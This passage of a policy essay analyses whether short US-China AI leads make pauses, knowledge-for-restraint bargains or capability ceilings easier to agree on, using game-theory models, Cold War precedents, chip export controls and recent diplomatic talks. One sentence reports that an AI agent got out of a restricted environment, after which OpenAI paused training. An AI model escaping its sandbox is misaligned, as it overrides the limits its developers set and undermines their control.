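If the leader had started two years ahead, a follower that cheated for nine months at normal speed would still be 15 months behind. A leader with a seven-month lead has much less time to detect cheating, and it also needs time to restart its own research. If restarting takes two months, the leader must detect the cheating within five months to avoid being overtaken, or within six weeks if the follower is working at double speed.

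A secret programme might be slower than an open one. At half speed, the follower would need 14 months to catch up. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that a rival would probably notice. But a programme that relies on automated researchers would need to hire fewer people, though it would still need the chips.

During a pause, a state's lead in AI protects it if a rival cheats, and a short lead protects it less. This is a problem for the optimistic argument that a leader gives up little in a deal because its lead will soon expire anyway.

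A lead expires because the other side keeps working. In a pause, the honest state has stopped, so a cheater's lead grows until someone notices. Cheating could therefore matter even if no state can do much with a lead of seven months, let alone two. As a result, a short lead can make a state more willing to share what it knows but less willing to stop work.

In an agreement to pause AI development, the follower never has a lead to protect it if the other side cheats. If the leader cheats by working at normal speed for three months while the follower pauses, its lead grows from seven months to ten.

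Better monitoring would help both sides. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Such evaluators could probably spot a secret training run much sooner than a rival's spies could.

Inspectors would see information that could help a rival catch up, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's assessment. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether the redactions mattered. An agreement between states might use a similar arrangement, but the Chinese government would have to trust an inspector whose evidence it couldn't see.

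### Trading knowledge for restraint

A preliminary 2022 working paper by Stafford and Trager models a bargain in which the follower gives up the race and the leader keeps working but shares some of what it learns.

In the model, two states accumulate discoveries in basic AI. During the race, they split the benefit of the discoveries they have in common, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of any that it alone has made. Research costs money, does not always succeed, and occasionally causes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery at the frontier has a fixed chance of producing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

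Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between the two states never changes. The leader is certain to win the race. The follower gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, both go back to racing permanently. This threat stays believable because the gap between them is constant. The follower can rejoin the race as easily after ten years as on the first day, so the leader always has something to lose by breaking the deal.

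Paying the follower to stop its research can fail where sharing knowledge works. The leader would pull further ahead while it paid, until the follower was too far behind to be a threat and the leader could stop paying. A follower that expected this would restart its research before then. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the two would never make the deal. This commitment problem arises in the model when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off.

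Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one illustration, the result depends on how many discoveries separate the two states:

| Gap | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Refuses | Accepts | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Accepts | Accepts | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Accepts | Refuses | Race |

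A state that is very close behind the leader has too good a chance of winning to agree to slow down. If it is far behind, it isn't enough of a threat for the leader to offer it concessions in return for an agreement.

Surprisingly, high stakes make an agreement easier to reach. In the illustration, losing the race reduces a state's payoff by 4 in every period. If the loss were only 1, the follower would accept the bargain whatever the gap, but the leader would always refuse because it would have less to fear from a race.

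The pattern holds only when basic AI is moderately valuable. If basic AI is worth little, a follower that is far enough behind will drop out of the race or accept a deal, but if it is worth a great deal, no gap is large enough to prevent a race.

The model can't show whether seven months is a good gap. In the illustration, a discovery takes two and a half periods on average, so the gap that works, two discoveries, equals five periods of research. Seven months is much too small a gap if a period is a year, but if a period is a month, it falls between the gap that works and the smallest gap that is too large.

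The bargain can hold without perfect monitoring. A follower that can research in secret may still prefer to keep the bargain when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree that it will share one at fixed intervals. But an unlucky leader might have nothing new to share when one is due, and the follower couldn't tell bad luck from a broken promise. This would presumably happen more often when the initial gap is small.

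Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to prohibit the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the weapons, including several that might soon have been able to build them, wanted something in return. The final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

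The comparison is reasonable but far from conclusive. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that security guarantees also mattered, and that some studies found countries receiving civilian help more likely to seek weapons. The superpowers also already had their weapons, while nobody yet has transformative AI.

The bargain is also weaker for AI because real followers copy the leader. In the model, the follower learns only from its own research or from what the leader chooses to share. A state that already gets many of the leader's ideas within months would gain little by conceding the race in return for what the leader shares.

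### Whether a decisive prize favours restraint

Katzke and Futerman also think that high stakes can favour cooperation. They take the assumptions of people who want the United States to race and draw the opposite conclusion:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this.
2. A rival would therefore see the leader's project as a threat to its survival and might attack it.
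3. A system that could defeat a superpower's military could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. Racing makes this more likely.
4. Even a system under control would give whoever ran it enormous power at home, which could end liberal democracy in the United States.
5. So each state should prefer that neither races, and should race only if it expects the other to.

AI competition between states has been called a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a state that is confident its rival will hold back has no reason to race.

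They acknowledge that a rival might hold back from attacking if it thought it could win the race itself. A short lead makes that more likely, but it also means the leader can't be sure of winning. Their argument doesn't support the optimistic thesis, because anyone who thinks AI leads expire harmlessly must reject its first premise.

A RAND study reaches a different conclusion about large prizes. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two equally placed countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first. Both countries will accelerate whatever the other does if:

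(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the left side is 2.4, so both countries race if the danger reduces their payoffs by 2. If the winner's advantage is short-lived and A is only 6, the left side falls to 1.2. Mutual restraint is then stable, though so is a mutual race. This supports the optimistic thesis, because a less valuable victory makes restraint easier.

The two papers differ on how the prize affects restraint because Abraham and colleagues hold the danger fixed as the prize grows, while Katzke and Futerman think the danger grows with it. If A rose to 20 in the example, the loss from the danger would have to exceed 5.4 for restraint to be stable. A decisive prize therefore favours restraint only if it increases the danger of racing faster than it increases the appeal of winning.

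Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and that can punish a cheater by accelerating from then on. Leaving out the returns from AI along the way, their condition for restraint becomes:

chance that AGI arrives before the rival can respond < c ÷ [(0.5 − x)(A − B)]

With the original numbers, restraint can last if that chance is below 83 percent. If the harm from the danger is only 0.5, the chance must be below 21 percent. Countries that would race if they could choose only once may therefore restrain themselves if they can detect cheating quickly enough. This conclusion would be harder to apply to a real leader and follower, because the two countries in the model start out even.

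### When one side is ahead

The moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues does include a lead. Its formulas give the lowest cost of a catastrophe, compared with the benefit of a safe victory, at which a joint pause is stable:

| What the winner gains over the loser | States are level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 70 percent as much | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller lead and a less valuable victory each make a joint pause easier. Roussel and colleagues count how quickly a victory leads to a military advantage as part of its value. A state should therefore find a pause more acceptable if it expects the winner's advantage to expire before it becomes useful.

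In Stafford and Trager's model, a follower that is too close refuses to deal because the bargain requires it to give up the race. A small lead helps in the moratorium model because a "pause" there means only that both sides take every precaution, and one of them still wins. Two level states each keep an even chance of winning, but a laggard that is 0.2 behind has only a 12 percent chance, so it must fear catastrophe much more to hold back.

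If a catastrophe would be bad enough, each state would pause even if its rival raced. For evenly matched states in the most intense rivalry, it would have to be about nine times as bad as a safe victory is good.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as harmful. Their evidence includes polls of Americans, public letters from researchers, and government safety institutes created from 2023 onwards. Little of it concerns China, and a joint pause needs both the United States and China to be worried.

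### Rules for military AI

A joint pause also needs a way to check that both sides comply. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, think civilian and military AI are so similar, and so mixed together, that inspectors would have to see both military and industrial secrets. Recent developments support Vaynman and Volpe's view, since frontier companies sell their models to the public and increasingly use them to build the next ones.

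A more limited proposal is for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring special hardware, separate networks or hidden digital marks. Members would sell military AI only to countries that followed the rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing markets. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of markets.

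Vaynman and Volpe's proposed cartel depends on leads being short. They assume that no great power will reach a major milestone well before the others, and that a state with a temporary lead won't know how large or lasting it is. They add that a cartel is possible only if secret advantages are short-lived and the gains from cheating are limited. If one state could use AGI to eliminate its rivals, the incentive to cheat might be too strong for any agreement.

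Their cartel would leave the leader's technical advantage largely intact, which should make it easier for a leader to accept than a pause or a ceiling. But it would be least effective in cyber operations, where a short lead is most useful. Vaynman and Volpe say civilian and military software is already hard to tell apart there, and that AI makes it harder.

### Who would gain from a ceiling

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who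 would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Suppose the leader reaches a limit in January 2028 and the follower in August. If each needs three months to demonstrate its own safeguards, the leader moves on in April and the follower in November, still seven months behind. If the follower can reuse the leader's safeguards, it moves on in August, only four months behind. If neither has adequate safeguards by August, the follower catches up with the leader at the limit.

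A follower gains most if an agreed limit on AI lasts a long time or if safety methods spread. This gives the leader a reason to keep its safety methods secret, even though sharing them would make everyone safer.

In Grieco's formula, a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times the amount by which the other state gains more, where k is how much it cares about that gap. Suppose a ceiling on AI makes each state 4 better off by reducing danger, but erasing the lead shifts 2 from the leader to the follower. The leader then gains 2 and the follower 6, so the deal is worth 2 − 4k to the leader, which signs only if k is below 0.5. If the lead is so brief that erasing it shifts only 0.5, the deal is worth 3.5 − k, and the leader signs if k is below 3.5. So although a short lead makes cheating more dangerous, it also makes a ceiling much easier for the leader to accept.

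This assumes that both countries take part. If only American companies accepted the limits, a Chinese follower would gain, as it does when the leader pauses alone. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time after an AI agent got out of a restricted environment in September, which the company said came "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, a concern that applies to American competitors as well as Chinese ones. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, also acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and complementary national and international standards, with the United States leading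 the effort. Beijing might distrust limits designed by its rival.

The choice of measure could also favour one side. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan warned that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to do things like write code and solve science problems.

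A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning without breaking the rule. Kaplan thinks a limit on perplexity alone would push companies to do this. The side that was better at reinforcement learning would then have the advantage, and a follower could match the leader's practical ability while still having a worse perplexity score.

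Checking compliance with the ceiling would also be hard, because companies rarely publish these scores and outsiders can't test a model they have no access to. Checking would matter most after the follower reached the ceiling. Neither state would then have a lead to protect it from the other's cheating, and a state that secretly trained a better model would be ahead as soon as the model worked.

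## What states have done with temporary technological leads

If a government expects its lead to end soon, the optimistic thesis implies that it will be more willing to make a deal, while the pessimistic thesis implies that it will hurry, hoard its advantage or consider an attack. Three Cold War leads, lasting from four months to about five years, offer a rough test of both. The superpowers did not agree to limit the technology in any of these cases before the follower caught up.

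### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years, from the first US test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the US government's scientific advisers, had predicted in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. They concluded that only international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks could make the country secure.

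This closely resembles the optimistic argument about AI, but other officials expected a longer lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

Governments tried to cooperate. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list seven proposals for controlling atomic energy between July 1944 and June 1946. Bush and Conant's thinking shaped the American proposal, under which an international authority would own and monitor dangerous nuclear technology. The financier Bernard Baruch added penalties for cheating that no great power could veto. He presented the plan at the United Nations on 14 June 1946, according to the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan*.

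The two sides disagreed about who should make concessions first. Under the American proposal, the United States would keep its monopoly while the new authority was being set up, according to the History Channel's *This Day In History*. This would have stopped Soviet research while only the United States knew how to build a bomb. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks within three months, with inspection to be settled later. His plan would have ended the American lead at once, in return for a promise that nobody could yet check.

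On 30 December 1946 the UN commission adopted Baruch's report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Because the lead would be short, Bush and Conant had a reason to offer a deal, but Stalin also had a reason to refuse one, since he could expect to have his own bomb before long. He had ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and his spies were helping. According to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, information from the physicist Klaus Fuchs was a key factor in Soviet progress. In Stafford and Trager's model, too, a close follower refuses to give up the race.

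Concern about relative gains doesn't fully explain the failure. Stalin would probably have objected to foreign inspectors on Soviet soil under any plan, and the two governments were already quarrelling over Eastern Europe. The United States was also reluctant to share with its allies. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

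### Why the United States did not attack

Some prominent people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who expressed the logic of a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars have thought, according to a review on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF. His article *A "Wasting Asset"* covers 1949 to 1954, and its title refers to the worry that American nuclear superiority would shrink with time.

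The best-known public calls for preventive war came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. On 25 August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A week later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, who had said he was ready to attack if ordered. Time's *Background For War* reported that Americans went on talking about preventive war even after Truman had quieted official discussion of it. The United States still had a lead to lose in 1950, since it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had only a handful.

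There were several reasons not to attack during the monopoly itself:

- The United States had only 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948.
- A military committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.
- The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread but met powerful American resistance, because it meant attacking first.
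- Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 saw no need to decide in 1948.

The first two reasons support the optimistic premise that turning a technological lead into military advantage takes time, since four years of atomic monopoly did not give the United States a reliable way to win a war. The last reason fits Bas and Coe's finding that secrecy can protect a follower.

Losing its nuclear monopoly made the United States compete harder. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. *NSC-68*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, describes how he also asked for a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet Union's new capabilities. American defence spending had more than tripled by 1953, but the Soviet bomb was only one cause. *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998) names both the bomb and the Communist victory in China as sources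 of American anxiety in 1949, and the Korean War began in June 1950.

The next lead was shorter, though its length depends on what counts as catching up. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some of the same physics, but it did not test one of the same basic design until three years after the American test. The two countries did not agree to stop developing hydrogen bombs during either period.

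### Sputnik

The Soviet lead in satellites is the closest of the three in length to the American lead in AI. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States launched Explorer 1 119 days later, on 31 January 1958.

The main American response came after the United States had caught up. The Defense Department set up a new research agency, ARPA, on 7 February 1958. President Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July, and on 2 September he signed another that provided about $1 billion for education, much of it in science, mathematics and languages. These measures suggest that the end of a lead is not enough to calm a rival.

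Part of the explanation is that the United States had matched the Soviet satellite but not the rocket that launched it. Explorer 1, the first American satellite, reached orbit less than four months after Sputnik 1, but it weighed only 14 kilograms. Sputnik 2, launched in November 1957, weighed about 508 kilograms, about 36 times as much. A rocket that could lift half a ton into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

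The Soviet Union also stayed ahead in human spaceflight. It put Yuri Gagarin into orbit on 12 April 1961, ten months before the United States did the same with John Glenn. During those months, President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a person on the Moon. The Americans were responding to a rival that kept reaching milestones before them, much as China might respond to American AI companies today.

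Soviet leaders used this lead for political gain, which took far less time than building weapons. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles that the Soviet Union didn't yet have in significant numbers. His boasts frightened Americans into building more missiles, which probably left the Soviet Union less secure.

Domestic politics also enlarged the American response to Sputnik. Eisenhower was fairly calm, partly because American spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, but newspapers and Congress were much less so. A theory that treats the United States as a single decision-maker weighing how long the Soviet lead would last leaves out much of what happened.

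The United States and the Soviet Union both looked for agreements during the space race. In January 1958 Eisenhower proposed reserving outer space for peaceful purposes, which would have restrained the Soviet Union where it was ahead. The Soviet government replied that the United States should also give up its foreign military bases, an area where the Americans had the advantage. That deal failed, but competition in space didn't prevent restraint in nuclear testing, which both countries suspended from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

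### Missiles with several warheads

The third case, missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), is the clearest example of a leader refusing to bargain away a temporary lead. Each missile carries several warheads that can hit different targets. The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and began deploying them in 1975, about five years behind.

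MIRVs make striking first more attractive. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one enemy missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses two missiles for each one it destroys. With three warheads, each of its missiles can destroy 1.5 of the enemy's, and with ten, it can destroy five. If both sides have MIRVs, each has reason to fear the other's first strike.

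The United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning MIRVs during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in November 1969. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend further deployment of strategic weapons. That month the American negotiators proposed banning the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with on-site inspections. The Soviet negotiators proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests.

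Each proposal suited the side that made it. The United States had already done much of its testing, so its proposed test ban would have left the Soviet Union without a proven system. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up in testing while American factories stopped. The Soviet Union was also very unlikely to accept inspectors.

The agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972 limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. American officials could accept the smaller number partly because their lead in MIRVs gave them more warheads.

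The United States was first to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target (MIRVs), but its advantage lasted only a few years. Soviet missiles were larger, and the biggest could eventually carry ten warheads, compared with three on the American Minuteman III. By the late 1970s many American officials feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the SALT arms control talks, said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world in which both sides had MIRVs.

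The optimistic argument, that a temporary lead gives a state reason to negotiate limits, would have been good advice for the United States in 1970. Its lead in MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target) was going to end, and a ban might have prevented the Soviet threat that followed. But American officials had some reason to value a five-year lead, because they could go from first test to deployment in less than two years. They also wanted MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and they doubted that satellites could verify a ban once testing was complete. The two countries were capable of serious bargains, since they signed a treaty limiting missile defences at their 1972 summit.

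### How little three cases can prove

If competition intensified in all three cases, that might look like good evidence that temporary leads intensify competition. Suppose competition intensifies after 80 percent of temporary leads if the pessimists are right, and after 50 percent if leads make no difference. The chance of it intensifying in all three cases would then be 51 percent if the pessimists are right and 12.5 percent if leads make no difference, so the result would favour the pessimists by about four to one.

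That calculation treats the cases as a random sample, which they are not. Sputnik is famous largely because Americans reacted so strongly to it. A four-month lead that alarmed nobody would be much harder to find in a history book. If only leads that alarmed a rival become well known, we would expect to find three alarming cases under either view, so they don't support one over the other.

The cases also involve the same two countries and are connected. Both sides wanted better missiles because they had nuclear weapons, and the missiles made satellites and MIRVs possible. Two of the three leads lasted for years, while the lag in AI is months. Koubi's test of the arms-race model used the same rivalry, so it adds less evidence than an independent case would.

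These cases can rule out very strong claims. Sputnik shows that a lead of a few months doesn't always calm the follower, and the nuclear monopoly shows that a leader about to lose its advantage doesn't always attack.

### American chip controls

AI is a more direct test, but it is still unfinished. American officials set their goal before there was much of a gap between American and Chinese models to measure. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States should "maintain as large a lead as possible". Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* reports that Sullivan used the idea of a race to justify the chip export controls that began on 7 October 2022.

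A government that wants the largest possible lead cares a great deal about relative gains. If that concern fell as the gap narrowed, the controls should have loosened when China was close and tightened when it was further behind. They mostly didn't:

| Date | China's position at about that time | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | No Chinese model had matched GPT-4, released seven months earlier | Tightened the chip controls |
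| April 2025 | DeepSeek had produced its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI's | Restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but let sales resume in July |
| December 2025 | About eight months behind | Announced that China could buy the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Around four to five months behind in July | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries |

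Only the first row clearly fits the optimistic prediction. The government tightened controls in April 2025 and November 2026, when China seemed close, and loosened them in December 2025, when China was further behind. This looks more like the behavior of a leader that worries when its rival gets close. But there are only four decisions, and each has other likely causes.

The United States imposed the April 2025 restriction during a trade war with China and reversed it in July as the two governments were easing that conflict. The H200 decision gave the US government a 25 percent share of the sales. A new president with different views on trade and China had taken office in January 2025.

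The November 2026 rule has an especially complicated history. It restricts exports of advanced AI chips to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Exporters will also need licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), connected the rule with a scandal over which Jensen Huang had just lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive. Officials had also been investigating the diversion of chips to China since 2024, and senior members of the administration disagreed about the controls.

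Rendall and colleagues reasonably take the repeated loosening as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race, but selling the H200 is also compatible with caring about relative gains. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H200 a second-tier chip and said it was still the best one China could buy. American companies could earn money from China while keeping better chips at home, which is close to the policy of staying a few generations ahead that Sullivan had abandoned.

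Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right about the reason, China is giving up computing power now to avoid depending on its rival later. Ryan Hass, one of the Brookings contributors, thinks the controls contributed to this by reducing China's reliance on American products and speeding up its drive for self-sufficiency. A lead of many years in chips gives the United States something to protect even when its lead in models is only a few months.

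China has begun to protect its own technology too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft might equally be meant as leverage in negotiations, or be a sign that a country only months behind the leader has knowledge worth guarding.

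### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China have talked more about AI as the measured lag between them has shortened. They held their first official talks on its risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. R. David Edelman, another Brookings contributor, recalls that five years earlier some serious defence officials in each capital had suspected the other country of giving AI control, or something close to it, over nuclear launches.

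China and the United States expanded their talks on AI in 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in September that the two sides had discussed AI for the first time within their trade consultations. On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement refers to "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI, and the Chinese statement says "AI".

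Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

Agreements like these are weak evidence of how much either state cares about relative gains, because that concern makes no difference when both gain equally. Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons reduces the danger to both countries by about the same amount. Bessent said that this agreement had nothing to do with competition.

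A planned exchange on testing is much closer to the safety exchange in which the leader might hesitate. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American companies probably have more to teach, so China might gain more from the exchange. If the United States shares methods that would help Chinese developers, that will be better evidence of a low k than any joint statement, but sharing only what is already public will show very little.

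*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the US-China dialogue doesn't commit either country to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. After the summit, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

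On this evidence, American concern over relative gains has not clearly fallen as China has narrowed the US lead. Cooperation has grown, but mainly where neither side has to give up an advantage. Even that growth could have causes other than the narrowing lead. The same summits dealt with tariffs and farm exports, and the two governments may have discussed AI partly to improve relations generally. A year of worrying AI incidents could also have increased the absolute gains from cooperation without changing either side's concern over relative gains.

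### Whether China is racing

The test depends on Chinese as well as American behaviour. If China isn't trying to reach superintelligence first, the apparent race between the two states may be mostly a race among American companies.

Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and fewer technology controls in AI than in the nuclear arms race. They also find that China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest that it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying on this issue comes from technology companies, which could gain from government support or lighter regulation.

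Official American statements fit this account. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, by contrast, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and sets a target of over 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

China may be competing harder than its government's public statements suggest. Such statements are poor evidence about a secret programme, just as the Soviet Union did not publicise its bomb project in 1946. Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described a path to artificial superintelligence, and a state could take over such work if it came to believe in it. The draft controls of October 2026 make it harder to argue that China leaves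 its AI technology unguarded. Hass dislikes the idea of a race but expects that China won't passively accept second place.

China's shortage of computing power makes it even harder to tell from its behaviour whether it is uninterested in the AI race or unable to move faster. A country that badly wanted to win but couldn't get enough chips might also publish its models, concentrate on practical uses and call for international rules. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing if it became convinced that the United States already was.

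### What officials might do in a crisis

No government has had to respond to a rival that was about to build AGI, but RAND has simulated the situation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an imaginary American president and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted the government's help.

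Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also influenced how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

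These results fit the claim that beliefs about lock-in matter more than the length of the lead, since participants gave different advice on the same scenario. But the participants came with their own beliefs, so the exercise can't show that those beliefs caused the advice. Someone who already distrusted China might have been more inclined both to expect a lasting advantage and to recommend a hard line.

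The exercise also had no real Chinese government to respond, and nobody faced the consequences of being wrong. Girven, writing in RAND's newsletter on AGI, says such exercises are meant for preparedness, not prediction. One request from the participants seems likely to apply in a real crisis. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a durable advantage, because they couldn't decide what to do until they had decided how much time they had.
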